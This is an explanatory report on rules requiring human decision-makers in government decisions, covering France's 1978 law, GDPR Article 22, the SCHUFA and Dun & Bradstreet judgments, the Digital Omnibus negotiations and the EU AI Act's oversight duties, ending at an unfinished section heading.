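# International agreements to keep human decision-makers in public administration

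## What is a human-decision requirement, and why might states need to agree on one?

A human-decision requirement is a legal rule that a person must make, approve or be able to review a government decision about someone. Most of these decisions are everyday ones, such as whether a family gets housing assistance, how much tax a shopkeeper owes, or whether an unemployed cook keeps a benefit. No such rule was needed when only officials could make them. France wrote an early one into law in 1978. Since then the African Union, Canada, China, the United States and Uruguay, among others, have endorsed some version in ethics guidelines, and according to *The right to human decision* the endorsers together govern most of the world's population. The versions differ greatly in what they cost a government and what they give the person concerned.

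### One claim under four rules

Suppose someone with multiple sclerosis, whose symptoms come and go, claims a disability benefit. The claimant can walk to the shops on a good day but cannot hold a cup on a bad one. The claim consists of a form, a doctor's letter and some hospital records.

Under the strictest rule, an official decides every case. The official reads the file, perhaps telephones to ask about the bad days, and signs a letter that gives reasons. The claimant may wait months for the letter, in the same queue as people with clearly valid claims. This rule costs the agency the most, because staff spend time on easy grants as well as hard cases.

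A law can instead require an official only for adverse decisions, meaning those that refuse, reduce or withdraw something or impose a burden. Software may then grant the benefit alone. If the hospital records meet its criteria, the claimant gets an answer the same day and is unlikely to mind that no official was involved. Otherwise, the file goes to an official. The agency saves time on straightforward grants but loses its chance to catch mistaken ones. It also has to define "adverse", because its statistics may count an award at half the rate the claimant asked for as a grant, even though the claimant sees it as a refusal.

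Review on request goes further by letting the machine decide every claim, with an official looking only if the claimant asks. A sick person then has to understand the refusal letter, suspect a mistake and object before the deadline. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost her federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. The agency spends less on review when fewer people request it, so it has an incentive to keep requests low.

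Under the loosest rule, officials supervise the system rather than individual cases. They set its thresholds, check samples of its decisions, compare error rates between groups and can switch it off. Probably nobody reads this claimant's file. The supervisors may discover that the software misjudges fluctuating illnesses in general and fix the problem for thousands of people at once, which a single appeal would rarely achieve, but they are unlikely to discover an error that affects only this claimant. Staff costs hardly rise with the number of claims. It is debatable whether such a rule is a human-decision requirement, because the claimant has no way to get a person to review the decision.

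*The right to human decision* also describes two other designs. One is a right to opt out of machine decisions in advance, which would let the claimant knowingly choose the slow queue. The other is a ban on machines in particular kinds of decision, which is stricter than having an official decide every case because the official could not use the software either.

### When software recommends and an official signs

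A solely automated decision is one that an authority reaches without meaningful human involvement. Decision support is software that recommends or scores while an official formally decides. Many laws apply only to solely automated decisions, so their coverage depends heavily on how the two are distinguished.

Nevada's plan for contested unemployment claims is close to that line. A generative AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and, if they agree, signs and issues the decision. If they disagree, they revise it, and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the plan's aim of cutting the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

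Formally, the Nevada system only supports decisions, and a human referee decides every case. But meaningful human involvement requires someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. The referee has the authority and, on paper, the information, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript, let alone to disagree with a machine's analysis of it. Only disagreement triggers an investigation. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people merely rubber-stamp a system's output.

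A rule on "solely" automated decisions would cover nothing if any human contribution exempted a decision, because people write the programs. Lawyers saw this problem long before generative AI. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) therefore read "solely" in a relative way, so that a decision bearing an official's name still counts as solely automated if nobody actively assessed the machine's result before it became final. Huq reaches a similar conclusion. People shape a system when they design and train it, so a meaningful requirement has to call for human judgement after the system has dealt with a particular person.

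Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and would refuse 40,000 of them, and one in ten refused claimants asks for a review. Suppose also that a proper decision takes three hours, as a ruling in Nevada did before the tool was introduced.

| Arrangement | Cases a person handles | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Official decides every case | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Official decides refusals only | 40,000 | 120,000 |
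| Official reviews on request | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Officials supervise, checking a sample of 1,000 files | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Official signs every case after five minutes | 100,000 | about 8,300 |

If a law requires a human decision in every case, an official can formally comply by signing each one after five minutes, which takes less staff time than a real review for the few people who ask. Such a law can therefore protect people less than one that rarely requires a human decision, depending on how long officials have for each case.

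### What the human is there for

The usual argument for human decisions begins with people who don't fit the pattern. An official can notice that a doctor's letter describes a claimant on a good day and ask about the other days. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue more broadly in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, which those who would replace flawed officials with machines tend to leave out.

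Hearings are also a reason to require a human decision-maker. The claimant may know the one fact that settles the case, and needs someone to tell it to. Even Huq, who opposes a general right to a human decision, grants that a hearing is arguably hard to make sense of without a person who listens or reads the submissions.

A claimant can see from the reasons for a decision what to dispute, and having to write those reasons also affects the official. An official who must justify a refusal thinks about reputation, colleagues, and the unpleasantness of losing on review. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats this pressure as a large part of the purpose of giving reasons. An explanation produced by software may be useful to the claimant, but it puts nobody under the same pressure, because software has no reputation to lose.

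When a human makes a decision, someone is also responsible for the result, and a court or a superior can question that person. Deciding someone's fate also means standing above them. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* objects that automated decisions might suggest, at least to some people, that machines stand above human beings.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines arguments of this kind one at a time and finds that none supports a general right. On accuracy, machines often do better than people at tasks both can do. One study that Huq cites estimated that machine forecasts in domestic-violence cases could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 per cent. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes and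 went back to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate.

Huq argues that concern for dignity can also favour automated decisions. In a mass system such as welfare, a hurried and powerful stranger often examines claimants' failings and may simply dislike them. Claimants already live with stigma, and an impersonal system might spare them some of it. Officials' minds are also not much easier to read than software. Huq shares the worry that machine learning gives the state more power over the public, but doubts that individuals acting separately, each with a right to see an official, would do much to correct this.

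Huq would give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a human decision-maker. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* calls more simply for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and adds that the public's preference for humans may fade.

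This is a serious challenge, mainly because it compares machines with the officials that agencies actually employ, but it has limits when applied to the disability claim. Huq's evidence on accuracy comes largely from criminal justice, where a later event, such as a new offence, can show whether the forecast was right. Huq also excludes decisions that have an ethical element or that lack a sound measure for the machine to predict. Welfare is on Huq's list of suitable fields, but no later event reveals whether a person with a fluctuating illness was "really" disabled enough, so a system trained on past awards learns what past officials thought.

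Technical limits also change. Huq based them on the predictive tools of 2020, which sorted people into categories, while Nevada's tool works through the evidence in a single case and writes an analysis. If officials are kept only because machines cannot yet do the work, the reason for keeping them weakens as machines improve. The argument that somebody must answer for the result applies however well the machine works. Huq leaves some room for this argument by objecting to a general individual right while accepting that human decisions can be a useful part of institutional design in particular places. A rule that officials must decide disability refusals could be consistent with the whole critique.

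### From the French law of 1978 to the 1995 Directive

The French parliament adopted its law on computing, files and liberties on 21 December 1977, and it became law the following month. Under Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision that appraises human conduct may rest on an automated profile of the person, but an administrative or private decision may use such a profile if it is not the *sole* basis. Huq's article describes the second clause as an extension of the same rule, but the French word *seul* ("sole") meant that a benefits official could use a profile so long as something else also counted. The 1977 text therefore already distinguished between solely automated decisions and decision support.

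Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when its results were used against them. The law also set up an independent commission. A public body needed the commission's reasoned opinion before processing personal information by computer, unless a statute authorised the processing. If the opinion was unfavourable, the body could proceed only with the agreement of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. So the 1978 law combined a rule about individual decisions with supervision of whole systems.

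Bygrave counts less than a handful of countries with similar provisions before 1995, when the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive, which required every member state to pass matching national legislation. A later French government bill before the Assemblée nationale described the Directive as one that France had largely helped to inspire. Article 15 of the Directive gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or other significant effects and rests solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

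Bygrave quotes two reasons given by the European Commission, which proposed the Directive. The first was that people should have a role in important decisions about them, and would lose that role if institutions judged only their "data shadow". The Commission also feared that officials would give too much weight to a result that looked objective, and so abdicate their own responsibility. This second reason is an early description of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

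Article 15 was a fairly weak safeguard. It required states to grant a right, so a government could keep using automated decisions until somebody objected. On Bygrave's reading, the organisation then had to re-examine its criteria critically, but did not have to change them. States could also authorise solely automated decisions by law, an exception that mattered especially for public authorities, provided that the law also protected the legitimate interests of the people concerned. Bygrave expected Article 15 to affect companies more than governments, since administrative law in many countries already offered appeals against officials. Huq found that it had little effect on anyone, and found only one German judgment that touched on the right. The judgment held that credit scoring fell outside it.

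The Directive did, however, turn a peculiarly French rule into a shared European one. The rule continues today in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers automated individual decision-making, including profiling. The Directive also barred member states from blocking the flow of personal data to one another on data protection grounds, so a strict state could not block transfers to a lax neighbour and had to rely on a common standard. Its stated objects were privacy and the free movement of data, not the speed or cost of government.

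Employing human decision-makers takes time and money. A state that keeps them while others automate may be at a competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage might disappear if the other states bound themselves to keep human decision-makers too.

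## What does Article 22 of the GDPR require of public authorities?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR has applied across the EU since May 2018 and, unlike the 1995 Directive, needs no national law to implement it. It binds the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, so it covers benefits agencies as well as banks. But member states may pass laws that authorise automated decisions, and public authorities mostly rely on those laws.

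### When the right applies

The right applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads "decision" broadly, relying on the wider word "measure" in Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. An agency that stops a payment without writing to anyone has still made a decision.

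An agency's decision on a claim almost always clearly has the legal or similarly significant effects that bring it under Article 22. The Article 29 Working Party, in which the EU's national data protection authorities sat until 2018, gave examples in its guidelines on automated decisions (WP251), including the grant or refusal of child or housing benefit, refusal of entry at a border, and refusal of citizenship. Favorable decisions have legal effects too, so an agency needs the same legal authority to let software alone grant a disability claim as to let it refuse one.

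Steps before a decision are harder to classify. Suppose software picks a claimant for a fraud investigation. The effect is legal and immediate if the agency suspends the benefit while it investigates, but the claimant never notices if an investigator glances at the file and closes it. Many cases fall in between, such as a home visit or three months of letters demanding bank statements. Under the guidelines, an effect is more likely to be significant if it lasts, changes how the person behaves or what they can choose, or leads to exclusion or discrimination, but these criteria help only a little in classifying the home visit.

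### Why an agency usually needs a law

Under Article 22(2), the right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. A benefits claimant has no contract with the agency. Consent is rarely a valid basis either, because people must give it freely, and recital 43 warns against relying on it where one side is much more powerful, particularly where that side is a public authority. Someone who needs the benefit to pay the rent has little real choice about consenting. Contract and consent therefore matter to public bodies mainly in roles they share with companies, such as hiring staff or opening customer accounts at a municipal utility.

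That leaves Article 22(2)(b), which permits an automated decision if a law that applies to the controller authorises it and lays down "suitable measures" to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Under recital 41, a government decree can be enough, without an act of parliament, if the national constitution allows it, the decree is clear and people can foresee how it will apply. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as possible purposes. A state may therefore automate a whole class of decisions if it first legislates and includes these safeguards, and member states have used this freedom very differently.

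Article 22 should be clearer about how much protection a law authorising automated decisions must contain. Article 22(3) lists three minimum safeguards: the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view, and to contest the decision. But it requires them only for decisions based on contract or consent. Read literally, Article 22 would allow a national law to authorise automated refusals of disability benefit without giving claimants the right to reach an official, as long as the law contained other suitable measures.

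The Court of Justice largely closed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which is mainly about credit scores. Relying on recital 71, the Court said that a national law under Article 22(2)(b) must provide for sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors, and protection against discrimination. It added that these measures include "at least" the same three rights. This passage is part of the Court's reasoning, not its formal answer, but a national judge would need a good argument to depart from it.

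An official must actually decide every case that has significant effects, unless national law authorises automated decisions, in which case the agency has to provide human review on request. A single national measure can therefore replace the first arrangement with the second and remove most of the staff costs.

Article 22(4) forbids solely automated decisions based on special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. The two exceptions are when the person has explicitly consented and when the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest under a proportionate law. In both cases, the agency must also have suitable safeguards. An official may normally read a claimant's hospital records under a different ground in the GDPR, which covers social security and social protection, but Article 22(4) does not include that ground.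 A government that wants software to decide disability claims therefore has to justify using health data under one of the two exceptions, even if its officials have lawfully used the same records for years.

Sensitive data also includes data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. In a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner could amount to processing sensitive data, because it can reveal sexual orientation. Article 22(4) may therefore apply to a housing-benefit system that takes household members into account, even if its designers don't expect it to.

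### When an official's involvement counts

An agency can also avoid Article 22 by keeping a person in the process, since the decision is then no longer based *solely* on automated processing. The Working Party anticipated that controllers would be tempted to fake human involvement for this purpose. Under WP251, the oversight must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party in May 2018 and endorsed the guidelines on its first day.

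Authority is the easiest part to satisfy on paper, since an agency can write it into a job description. Competence requires training and some understanding of what the software can and cannot do. Considering all the relevant data is the hardest part. An official who sees only a score and a recommended outcome cannot do this, and neither could one who has only the five minutes per case planned in Nevada. The guidelines set no minimum time, but their requirements imply that an official must have enough time to consider the data.

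The Working Party also wanted controllers to record the degree and stage of human involvement in the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires before risky processing begins. However, the assessment describes a plan, and officials under pressure to clear a backlog may work quite differently.

The same standard applies when an automated decision is lawful and a claimant asks for human intervention. The reviewer must be able to change the result and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the claimant has added. An official who checks only that the software ran correctly would not provide this safeguard.

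In its guidelines, the Working Party also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. At least for regulators, this removed the weakness in the 1995 Directive that let automated decisions continue until somebody objected. Guidelines don't bind courts, but the Court of Justice took the same view in SCHUFA.

### The SCHUFA judgment and officials who follow a score

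SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A person identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only its customers made decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (C-634/21).

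The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. Producing the score was profiling, and nobody disputed that it was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score already affected the applicant significantly.

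The Court was also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The credit bureau would not have to explain the automated decision to the applicant, because it would formally have made none. The bank would have to explain it but would usually not know how the score was calculated. Splitting the work between two companies would then be enough to avoid Article 22. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German statute on scoring could authorise the practice under Article 22(2)(b), but said that such a statute must also respect the GDPR's general principles.

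Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 1,000 disability claims as doubtful, and the officials who formally decide them refuse 960. By analogy with SCHUFA, the flag may itself be the decision, even though officials sign the refusals. The agency would then need a law under Article 22(2)(b), and either that law or a second one would have to cover the health data. If a separate government data office produced the flags, that office would need legal authority too.

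The legal question is whether the score drove the refusals, and the figure of 960 doesn't prove that it did. Careful officials who read every file would also refuse 960 claims if 960 claims were bad. Answering the question requires knowing roughly what the officials would have done without the score. The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly" and relied on the national court's findings. An agency therefore can't derive a safe rate of disagreement from the judgment. Setting officials a quota of overrides would be a mistake, since overriding correct recommendations helps nobody.

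WP251 and SCHUFA can also lead to different results. Under WP251, the official must have authority and competence and must look at the data, while the SCHUFA test is how much weight the score carries in the outcome. An official could meet every WP251 requirement and still follow the software almost every time because they honestly trust it. It is uncertain which test would prevail, but after SCHUFA an agency would be unwise to rely on job descriptions and training certificates alone.

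There is a respectable argument that SCHUFA does not apply within a single agency. The Court's formal answer refers to contracts, and the gap in protection that worried it arises between two companies. Within one agency, the claimant knows whom to ask, and the agency can explain both the score and the refusal. But if the judgment did not apply there, an official's signature would be enough to take a refusal based on a score outside Article 22, which is much the same evasion that the Court wanted to prevent.

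Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to a public body two weeks later, on 21 December 2023 (Ro 2021/04/0010). The Austrian employment service, AMS, had developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they were offered. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but a lower court lifted the prohibition, mainly because AMS counsellors had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that, after SCHUFA, the counsellors' formal final say was not enough, and that the lower court had to establish how far the score determined what they did. This supports the wider reading, since AMS both produced the score and used it.

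The Austrian prohibition also shows that the most important sanction for governments is a data protection authority's power to order an agency to stop using a system. Fines for breaches of Article 22 can reach 20 million euros, or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for a large company, but each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

### What the agency must explain

A claimant can hardly contest an automated refusal without knowing how it came about. Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to one's own data, therefore includes a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

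A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate CK's finances as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the assessment, and a federal court largely agreed. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it considered the bureau's explanation sufficient, and the Vienna administrative court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

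The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation isn't enough, because most people couldn't use either. The Court suggested that a controller might show how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a disability claimant might learn that the software gave no weight to a doctor's letter because it was more than a year old, and that a recent one would have led to a grant.

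A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot rule out access in advance for every case involving a trade secret. This part of the judgment matters to public authorities because many of them buy their software. An agency cannot refuse a claimant an explanation on the ground that its contract with the supplier forbids one, so it would do well to obtain the necessary information from the supplier before signing.

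The right to learn how the software works is firmly established only for decisions that Article 22 covers. An agency that successfully argues that its officials make the decisions therefore avoids Article 22 and also weakens the claimant's right to this information, although national administrative law will usually still require the agency to give reasons for refusing a claim. Agencies thus have two reasons to pass the test of human involvement on paper.

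### Police, borders and other gaps

The GDPR protects living people and their personal data. It does not cover a tax assessment of a company as such, or software that a city uses to choose which roads to resurface. National security is outside its scope because it is outside EU law. Article 23 allows member states to restrict Article 22 by legislation to protect interests such as public security, taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of people's rights intact. The EU's own institutions follow Regulation 2018/1725, which contains a rule nearly identical to Article 22.

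Police forces and prosecutors have a separate law, Directive 2016/680, which governs personal data used to prevent, investigate and punish crime. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision with appropriate safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention. The rule is narrower than Article 22, which also covers legal effects that are not adverse. It is firmer on human intervention because it gives suspects an express right to it, while a benefit claimant whose case falls under Article 22(2)(b) has to rely on the reasoning in SCHUFA for that right. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data.

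The Court of Justice considered a stricter requirement in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a Belgian case about air passengers. Under another EU directive, government units compare passenger records with databases and fixed risk criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review every match before the unit passes it on. The Court noted that, in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that the automated comparison had wrongly identified at least five out of six of the people it picked out. It required member states to give reviewers clear criteria, and it ruled out self-learning systems that could change the risk criteria without human involvement.

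Reviewers in that system evidently did reject the software's matches, and the setting helps to explain why. Officials had to check every match before the passenger suffered any harm, and they must have known that most matches were false. A benefits official who sees a mostly accurate system has far less reason to doubt its next recommendation.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. Its stated purpose was to simplify the rules, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* cites lighter regulation for people, businesses and administrations as part of the background. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member-state governments, decide on the package as equals.

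The Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a rule on when such decisions are allowed. Under its version, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the article's three existing conditions holds. The Commission also added that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

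EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically almost equivalent, because both allow an automated decision if a condition holds and forbid it otherwise. They would differ in doubtful cases, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and would have less reason to read the terms of a permission that way. In SCHUFA, the court relied partly on the article's protective purpose to decide a doubtful case.

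The addition on contracts would change more. Under WP251, automation isn't necessary for a contract if the controller has another effective and less intrusive way to achieve the same goal, and human review will often be one. EDRi expected the Commission's wording to make automated decisions the default in employment, credit and access to services. The addition would not affect a benefits agency, since it has no contract with its claimants. A city screening job applicants or a public bank making loans would have gained the same freedom to automate decisions as a private firm.

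Governments did not want to go so far. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council of the EU's first compromise text, of February 2026, appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. In May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) returned to the words "right not to be subject" and put the three conditions directly after them in the same paragraph. Recital 38 still clarified, for contracts, that a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could also make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive.

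A recital can influence how judges understand the word "necessary", but it cannot override the article. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council's habit of moving reforms out of the binding text. Cyprus, which then chaired the negotiations, defended its caution in a June 2026 note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Many governments were uneasy that the Commission had provided no impact assessment, and Cyprus believed that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles. The note left Article 22 and recital 38 as they had been in May, and its long list of simplifications achieved contains nothing on automated decisions.

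The May draft also repeats an old omission. It restates the three safeguards, including human intervention, but again applies them only to decisions based on contract or consent. The drafters worked on this paragraph more than two years after SCHUFA and could have extended it to decisions authorised by law. If the text becomes law in this form, a government might argue that legislators knew of the Court's reading and chose not to adopt it. The better answer is probably that they left the relevant words unchanged and so left the Court's interpretation in place, but the drafters could easily have avoided the argument.

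Governments did not agree until the autumn. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported that the ambassadors took the file off their agenda and left it to the next presidency, Ireland's. Another attempt failed on 7 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and the ambassadors agreed a 179-page negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The disputes in the last weeks were about cookies, trade secrets and small companies, so the May wording of Article 22 probably survived into the October position, though the earlier drafts are only indirect evidence of that.

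Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations cannot start until it does. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. The draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties side, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, by Rijo's count, and Rudl expects a position in February 2027. The current Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree.

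The most important change for public authorities may be to the right of access rather than to Article 22. The Omnibus would make access requests easier to refuse, and the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is part of the right of access.

| Subject | Commission proposal | Council drafts of May and June 2026 | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of Article 22 | Permission, "only where" a condition holds | Right not to be subject to the decision | All controllers, mostly in doubtful cases |
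| Laws authorising automation | Same condition as today | Same condition as today | Nobody |
| Necessity for a contract | Clarified in the article and recital 38 | Clarified in recital 38 | Companies, and public bodies acting as employers, lenders or suppliers |
| Access requests | Refusal if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection | Refusal if the controller can show an abusive intention | All controllers, including benefits agencies |

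Under the Commission's wording, an agency could argue that a claimant who wants an explanation to fight a refusal is pursuing a purpose other than data protection. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *FT v DW* (C-307/22), which gave a patient free access to dental records even though the patient wanted them for a claim against the dentist. The Council's May draft is much safer for claimants because it requires proof of an abusive intention, but the accompanying recital 35 includes a deliberate intention to burden public authorities among its examples. Authorities might soon use that phrase against a campaign group that encouraged thousands of claimants to ask how a risk score worked. The June note also kept open the option of requiring only reasonable grounds to believe that there was an abusive intention.

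The Omnibus would relax another transparency duty, the one to inform people when collecting their data, but public bodies would gain almost nothing from this. Neither version of the new exemption covers controllers that make automated decisions under Article 22. The May draft also excludes relations with public authorities from the exemption, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

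The EU's own institutions would get matching amendments at the same time, but the Council's drafts leave any adaptation of Directive 2016/680, which covers police, until after the Omnibus becomes law. Both versions keep the condition in Article 22(2)(b), so a government that wants software to decide benefit claims would still have to authorise it by law and provide safeguards, and another could still require an official for every refusal.

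## How far do the rules for governments differ from country to country?

Article 22 of the GDPR lets each EU member state choose which government decisions software may make alone, and states outside the EU have even more freedom. The EU's later AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates the software itself. It entered into force in August 2024 and imposes the same duties on authorities in all 27 member states, but those duties concern how people supervise a system. Whether software may refuse a disability claim without an official still depends largely on national law, so it varies from country to country.

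### Public uses that count as high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, lists most of the public-sector ones by purpose. The list covers software that evaluates people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or that grants, reduces, revokes or reclaims it. It covers police software that helps assess the risk that someone will offend, profiles people during an investigation or evaluates the reliability of evidence. It also includes systems that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that help judges interpret facts and law. The list omits taxation, although tax offices make very large numbers of automated decisions.

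A listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, this exception never covers a listed system that profiles people. The European Commission's *Essential Services* would classify software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even though a case handler takes over, because the flag can delay or suspend the benefit. It would exempt software that summarises medical reports, provided that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

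For the claimant with multiple sclerosis, the summary could matter more than the flag. If the summary leaves out the doctor's sentence about bad days, a hurried case handler may never learn of them. The exemption depends on the handler going back to the reports, but the summary is meant to save the handler that work.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* draws similar distinctions. A tool that infers an asylum seeker's region of origin from recorded speech is high-risk if an examiner uses the result to judge eligibility. A tool that transcribes and neutrally summarises an asylum interview is not high-risk unless it also assesses the applicant's credibility. These examples have limited legal weight. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) notes that the Commission was consulting on its draft classification guidelines until 23 June 2026.

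### Overseeing a system is different from deciding a case

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company or public body that develops a high-risk system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system.

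The agency that uses the system is its "deployer". Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out, requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This closely resembles the GDPR's test of meaningful human involvement, but it applies to oversight of the system. Article 26 does not require the overseer to read each claimant's file, and it leaves the agency free to organise its own staff. The Act sets no ratio of overseers to claims, so two trained officials watching error rates on a screen could perhaps oversee 100,000 claims a year. However, Article 14 requires measures that match the system's risks and autonomy, so a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, could object that two are too few.

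An overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation" but does not have to review every situation. In one of the Commission's examples, software checks an application against external databases and then generates the decision on social benefits. The Commission classes this software as high-risk, which makes it subject to the Act's duties, but does not treat the absence of an official as a reason to forbid it. The agency still needs a law that satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR.

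The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a human decision where software identifies people from their faces or other physical traits. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where governments most want the technology, if they consider it disproportionate. When police use biometric software to search for a suspect in recorded material, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output, and this rule has no such waiver.

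Public bodies have further duties under Articles 26 and 27. They must register their use of a high-risk system and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. If they have reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system, even if it only assists an official.

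Before first using most high-risk systems, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights. It must set out which groups are likely to be affected, what specific harms they may suffer, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. According to Gill-Pedro, a law scholar at Lund University, the European Parliament added this assessment, which the Commission had not proposed. Claimants probably benefit mainly because the agency must write down who oversees the system before it issues the first refusal, and must update the document if that changes.

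Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers adverse. The decision need not be solely automated, so an agency that avoids the GDPR's right to an explanation by keeping an official in the process can still owe one under the AI Act. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, this right is unlikely to achieve much in practice because it is confined to high-risk systems and overshadowed by the GDPR's equivalent. It does, however, cover decisions by officials who follow a score, where the GDPR's application is least certain.

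### The start dates after the 2026 amendment

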